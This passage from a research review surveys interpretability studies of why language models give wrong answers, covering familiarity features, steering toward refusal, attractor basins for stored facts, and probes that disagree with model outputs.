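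Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, provide the closest evidence linking association to repetition. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models short factual questions, ten times each, and measured how often the things named in the question and in the most common answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often these appeared together, the larger the share of samples that gave that answer. In the two smaller models, detectors also got worse as this overlap increased, and at the highest overlap most were barely better than guessing.

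The trend in consistency appears to cover right and wrong answers together, and correct answers may share more articles with their questions. The trend therefore doesn't show how strongly association affects the consistency of errors alone. Co-occurrence is also only a proxy for the information the model used. In one example, a model answered that the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to the Association for Computing Machinery in 2020, when the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong answer overlapped far more with "computer scientist" (0.0785) than with her name (0.0006). If the model relied on her profession, blocking attention from her name might barely change the answer, and Cheang and colleagues' test would then label the error unassociated.

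In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies in which a surname predicted an attribute, such as birthplace, with a chosen probability. They then changed people's middle names to create people who appeared nowhere in the training data. As the link between surname and birthplace grew stronger, the models' answers about these new people followed it more often, and detectors, including probes on hidden states, got worse. These errors depend on the subject's name even though the model has no facts about the person, so strong reliance on the subject doesn't establish that the model is recalling anything about them.

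A simple, direct test would be to sample 30 answers to each of Cheang and colleagues' prompts and count how many associated and unassociated errors fall into each behavioral category. Researchers would need to report the results for names and dates separately, because the two allow different numbers of answers.

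## Similar wrong answers with different internal causes

A model may answer wrongly because it recognizes a name but lacks the fact, because the prompt contradicts a fact it has stored, or because it has learned nothing about the subject. The answer can look the same in each case. Researchers have tried to tell such cases apart by looking for internal signals of what a model has learned, then changing those signals to see whether the model still answers.

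### Signals of familiarity

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that track whether a model recognizes a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models about the attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. For every feature, they then calculated a score at the last token of the name:

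score = (share of unknown entities on which the feature is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

A good feature for unknown entities scores close to 1, and reversing the formula's sign finds features for known ones. Features were ranked by their lowest score across the four entity types, so one active only on obscure basketball players would not rank highly. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-2B, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

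Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma-2-2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the direction for unknown entities made the model decline to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write along that direction, the model declined much less often. Adding the direction for known entities reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, which makes these strong interventions. The effects were weaker in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

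Adding the direction for unknown entities also made the attention heads that extract attributes attend less to the entity's name, even when the model knew the entity. A signal of unfamiliarity may therefore both encourage a refusal and limit what the model retrieves. If the model answers anyway, it has little information about the subject, as in the unassociated errors that Cheang and colleagues describe.

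In a larger, reasoning-tuned model, Qwen3.6-27B, Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a feature that separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with that feature alone did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse. Suppressing 200 features at once had a much larger effect than suppressing 200 random ones, but the effect was harmful. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to none. The model got very few of these questions right even before the intervention, so it may be unable to supply the attributes of an entity that counts as "known".

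### How a familiar name can lead to an error

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* how this gap between recognizing a name and knowing a fact can produce an error. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, by approximating its computation with interpretable features and tracing how these influenced one another on individual prompts. They found that "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model therefore names basketball as Michael Jordan's sport but declines to name one for the invented Michael Batkin.

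The model made a mistake when they asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and to answer "I don't know" if unsure. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The error seems to have arisen as follows:

1. The question activated the "can't answer" features by default.
2. Karpathy's name was familiar, so it activated the "known answer" features.
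3. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, although the model could not reliably name one of his papers.
4. The model still had to produce a title, and its associations with Karpathy's field supplied a plausible one.

When Lindsey and colleagues weakened the "known answer" features, the model declined to answer, which is good evidence that these features contributed to the error. The decision to answer had gone wrong separately from the retrieval of the title, so the model would still have made the mistake even if it could recognize familiar names perfectly.

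The trace covers a single prompt and doesn't show how the answers would vary across samples. The same misfire could produce a mistaken belief or a fabrication, depending on whether one title dominated the model's associations with Karpathy. We also can't tell how common such misfires are. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

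### Invented diseases, proteins and people

The Karpathy example involves a real and familiar person, whereas Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, studied questions about things that don't exist. They wrote 1,510 prompts in eight categories, such as celebrities, proteins, airports and medical conditions. Some prompts named real entities and others named invented ones, and the team checked that web searches returned no major results for the invented names. When they asked about the early signs of the invented "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", Llama-3-8B-Instruct listed headaches, numbness and weakness in the limbs.

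The classifiers used the hidden state at layer 14 just before the answer began, reduced to two dimensions. One trained on celebrities distinguished real from invented entities in the other categories with 95.8% accuracy. Results varied for classifiers trained on other categories, and the one trained on medical questions reached only 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

The signal depended on what the question asked. Accuracy on the other categories was 94.2% when Ardoin and colleagues trained on requests for a short biography of each celebrity, but 50.3% when they used the same names and asked for the last letter of each. They conclude that the classifier detects the model's response to a request for facts, not just whether the name is familiar. The name's familiarity may still be encoded at other tokens. Ferrando and colleagues found their features at the last token of the name, while Ardoin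 and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

To test whether the signal affected behavior, they steered the model along the direction from the celebrity prompts. With enough steering, the model responded that it could find no information on the invented disorder. Across the categories, stronger steering reduced invented answers, and moderate steering left answers about real entities largely intact. Very strong steering made the model respond that it had no information on real entities too. They compared several ways of calculating the direction but reported no comparison with random directions, so we don't know how much of the effect was specific to this direction.

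These results are weaker evidence about fabrication in general than the paper's title suggests, for three reasons. First, the classifier's labels describe the entity, not the answer. In one of the paper's examples, Llama correctly replied that there was no evidence of an invented film called "Echoes of a Silent Moon", but the paper still classed the prompt as confabulation. The classifier may therefore detect a problem with the question before the model has either invented an answer or declined to give one.

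Second, a question about an invented disease rests on a false premise and has no true answer, so a model might handle it differently from a question about an obscure person's birthday, where it is only missing a fact. Ardoin and colleagues also suggest that their single direction could combine several factors, such as an unknown topic and a tendency toward creative writing.

Third, they did not measure how answers varied across repeated samples. A model can invent the same fact consistently. Llama described the invented protein "Chlorokinase" as an enzyme in the Calvin cycle, the part of photosynthesis that fixes carbon. "Chloro" suggests chloroplasts and "kinase" suggests an enzyme, so the model could plausibly make the same guess every time. We would then call the answer a mistaken belief, even though the model had never encountered the protein.

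### A conflicting fact or no fact at all

Questions about real and invented entities leave some doubt about what a model has learned. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) avoided this doubt by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to link 1,600 made-up identifiers, such as E000836, to random five-digit codes. They then created two kinds of error. In the conflict condition, the prompt gave a different code from the one the model had stored. In the absence condition, the question was about an identifier absent from training.

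They explain the difference with attractors. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, like the bottom of a bowl for a rolling ball, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. On their account, each stored fact creates a basin in the space of hidden states. In a conflict, the stored code pulls the hidden state toward its basin while the code in the prompt pulls it elsewhere. When no fact is stored, the identifier has no basin of its own. In both cases, the final step of the model converts the hidden state into token probabilities, which can be highly concentrated.

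The researchers trained small additions to the weights, called adapters, in different parts of the model to find out which components create the basins. The table shows the results after training with 53 wordings of the question.

| Part of the model trained | Recalls the stored code | Reads a code from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: where to look | 12% | 95% |
| Attention: what to copy | 53% | 53% |
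| Feed-forward networks | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 100% | 0% |

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete infer that feed-forward networks form the basins and that attention steers between them. The pattern fits their account, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the feed-forward networks are much wider than the attention matrices, so the feed-forward adapter had several times as many trainable parameters for storing the codes.

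When the code in the prompt conflicted with the stored one, the model often produced a third code that matched neither. With one adapter, the prompt gave 34616 and the model answered 34619. In another test, the first digit matched the stored code about 77% of the time, but accuracy fell to near chance by the fifth digit. The entropy of the digit probabilities stayed flat throughout, so the model's output gave little sign of the error.

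The researchers also measured how far each hidden state was from the nearest basin. They estimated the center of a basin, *m*ᵢ, by averaging the hidden states for identifier *i* over several wordings. The distance for a new question *x* is then

δ(x) = minᵢ ‖h(x) − mᵢ‖

| Condition | Accuracy | Average entropy of the first digit | Distance to nearest center | Extra distance to second-nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
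| Stored code, no conflict | 100% | 0.000 | 22 | 111 |
| Stored code, conflicting prompt | 32% | 0.111 | 102 | 40 |
| No stored code | 0% | 0.382 | 133 | 9 |

In 96% of conflicts, the nearest center belonged to the right identifier. In the absence condition, the two nearest centers were almost equally far away, so the two kinds of error differed internally. Their outputs were similar, although the entropy in the absence condition was 0.382 bits, which is low for a choice among ten digits but more than three times the figure for conflicts.

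Entropy also separated errors with no stored code from correct answers quite well (AUROC 0.981), so the paper overstates its case when it calls output-based monitoring "blind by design". Entropy failed mainly on the roughly 13% of those errors where it was near zero. To catch every error, a monitor using entropy would have to reject 99.5% of correct answers as well, while one using distance would reject none.

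The perfect result for distance is partly due to how the researchers calculated it. Each trained identifier had a center based on its own hidden states, so a question about it would probably fall close to that center, while untrained identifiers had no centers. A useful control would be to calculate centers for untrained identifiers in the same way and check whether new wordings also fell nearby. If they did, a short distance would show only that the researchers had calculated a center for the identifier, not that the model had stored a fact about it.

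Distance also detected errors on 196 ordinary factual questions given to the model without any adapter, with an AUROC of 1.000 compared with 0.622 for entropy. This suggests that the result is not merely an effect of training on codes. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.858 for distance and 0.656 for entropy. Distance worked less well on adversarial reasoning questions.

Another unusual cause of the absence errors is that training the model to reply with codes apparently overrode its refusals. Before the adapter training, it declined questions about unknown identifiers, so the missing fact alone did not produce a confident answer. Afterwards, it invented codes for those identifiers.

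The absence condition may also contain two kinds of error. Of 60 questions about untrained identifiers, 31 ended in the basin of another identifier, and 29 did not settle in any basin. The first group had lower entropy (0.16 versus 0.44). A confident answer about an unknown identifier could therefore come from a state the model learned for a different one.

Other researchers use "attractor" to mean nearly the opposite. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) proposes that hallucinations have their own basins, and reports that pushing the hidden states of factual answers toward them makes errors more likely. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) proposes one basin for the correct continuation of a prompt and another for the hallucinated one. In its experiments, both continuations began from the same hidden state and separated at the first sampled token. Such an error would appear in only some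 samples, but each wrong answer could sound as certain as a right one.

### Detecting uncertainty without expressing it

A model might also have an internal signal that something is wrong and answer anyway. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) argue in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* that this is why models hallucinate. They compared 500 easy factual questions with 2,000 impossible ones, which rested on false premises or left out necessary information. A third set contained hard questions from TruthfulQA and PopQA, and the models answered only 20–30% of these correctly.

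At each layer, they calculated the direction from the average hidden state for factual questions to the average for uncertain ones. Near the end of Qwen 2.5, the average positions along this direction were −22.5 for factual questions, 93.9 for hard ones and 125.0 for impossible ones. Some separation was inevitable because they defined the direction by the difference between the groups. The question sets also differed in style and subject, which could account for part of the separation.

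They then looked for a link between this direction and the output. Small movements along it changed the output no more than small movements in random directions. Making words such as "unsure" more probable also required a change almost at right angles to it. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that the signal is present but weakly connected to what the model writes. To connect it, they used the following intervention on two base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B:

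1. They trained a classifier to distinguish factual from uncertain questions by the hidden state at a middle layer.
2. For each uncertain question, the classifier estimated the probability *P* that the question was uncertain.
3. They added a multiple of *P* to the model's score for a word such as "unsure":

   new score = old score + γP

Refusals rose from 0% to 100% in Llama and to 99.75% in Qwen. This shows that a classifier can use the hidden states to trigger a refusal, but not that the model contains a blocked route for refusing, because the added term goes straight to the output. A large enough γ will make "unsure" the most probable word whenever *P* is not close to zero. The published results don't include a refusal rate for easy questions, so we can't tell how often the method would reject good answers. If it refused every hard question, it would also reject the 20–30% that the models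 answered correctly.

The starting rate of 0% is also unsurprising, because base models lack the later training that teaches chat models to decline. In the chat models Ferrando and colleagues studied, internal signals of familiarity did affect refusals. Ruscio and Thompson report that instruction-tuned models were even less sensitive to their direction. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two teams used different directions, and Ferrando and colleagues added much larger vectors.

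Larger movements that steered factual questions toward uncertainty changed 99.75% of Llama's answers and 89.36% of Qwen's. But in a separate control at middle layers, random directions changed the most probable next token almost as often as the uncertainty direction did (74% versus 79% for Llama, and 26% versus 27% for Qwen). The uncertainty direction's effect differed more clearly from that of random directions in Llama's late layers and Qwen's early ones.

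According to Ruscio and Thompson, the same failure can lead a model either to guess, when the next-token probabilities are spread out, or to give a confident wrong answer, when a strong association dominates. If they are right, one mechanism could lead to fabrication on some questions and mistaken belief on others. However, they measured only next-token probabilities, which can be spread out even when the model gives the same answer each time, because it can begin that answer in many ways.

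### When a probe disagrees with the answer

Researchers had already tried to sort such mismatches between internal signals and outputs. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, gave two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, questions with two possible answers. They compared the probability that the model gave the correct answer with the probability that a linear probe gave it. They divided each scale at one third and two thirds, and defined three kinds of disagreement:

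- Confabulation: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept this term from earlier work and do not claim that the model intends to mislead.
- Heterogeneity: the probe and the model do better on different questions, so that one is often right where the other is unsure.

In their example, a model is asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no", the correct answer, 0.20, or 0.22 when only those two answers are counted. The same output would be classed as confabulation if the probe gave "no" a probability of 0.5, and as "deception" if the probe gave it 0.9. If the probe gave it 0.1, the probe and the model would agree on the wrong answer.

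Most disagreements were cases of confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where the models' own answers were right only 50–51% of the time. That is close to chance, so the prompt may have failed to draw out what they had learned. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per dataset and expect better prompts to change the results. On science questions, averaging the predictions of GPT-J and its probe gave 90.5% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the model alone and 88.6% for the probe alone, so the two must have made partly different errors.

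Later findings resemble two of these classes. Ruscio and Thompson describe confident answers given despite internal uncertainty, which is close to confabulation in this sense. Orgad and colleagues' probe picked a single answer of "Blaenavon" over 29 answers of "Caerleon". That result looked more like "deception", although the probe scored finished answers and its scores may not have been confident.

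The classes still depend on the probe as well as the model. With a better probe, the prediction for Sting might rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the error would change from confabulation to "deception" even though the model had not changed. The classes are therefore better seen as descriptions of a model and a probe together than as mechanisms.

### Mechanisms and the outputs they produce

The table lists the proposed mechanisms with the outputs researchers have observed. "Confident" means the answer expresses no doubt or its probabilities have low entropy. Blank cells mark outputs that the studies did not test or report. Only three rows contain evidence from repeated samples, which is needed to apply the three behavioral categories.

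| Mechanism | Study | Confident wrong answer | Uncertain wrong answer | Repeated samples | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar name suppresses refusal, but the fact is missing | Lindsey and colleagues | Yes | | | After weakening "known answer" features |
| Steering changes the signal of familiarity | Ferrando and colleagues | Yes | | | After strengthening the signal for unknown entities |
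| The model responds to an invented entity | Ardoin and colleagues | Yes | | | Sometimes without steering, more often with it |
| The prompt contradicts a stored fact | Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete | Yes | | | |
| No fact is stored | Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete | Yes, with near-zero entropy in about 13% of cases | Somewhat higher entropy in the rest | | Before training on codes |
| An internal signal of uncertainty hardly affects the output | Ruscio and Thompson | Yes | Yes | | When a classifier raises the score of "unsure" |
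| Sampling leads to the right or wrong continuation | *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* | | | Right and wrong answers to the same prompt | |
| The answer relies strongly on the subject | Cheang and colleagues | Yes | | Hard to tell from correct answers by consistency | 28% after refusal training |
| The answer relies weakly on the subject | Cheang and colleagues | | Yes | Less consistent than correct answers | 82% after refusal training |
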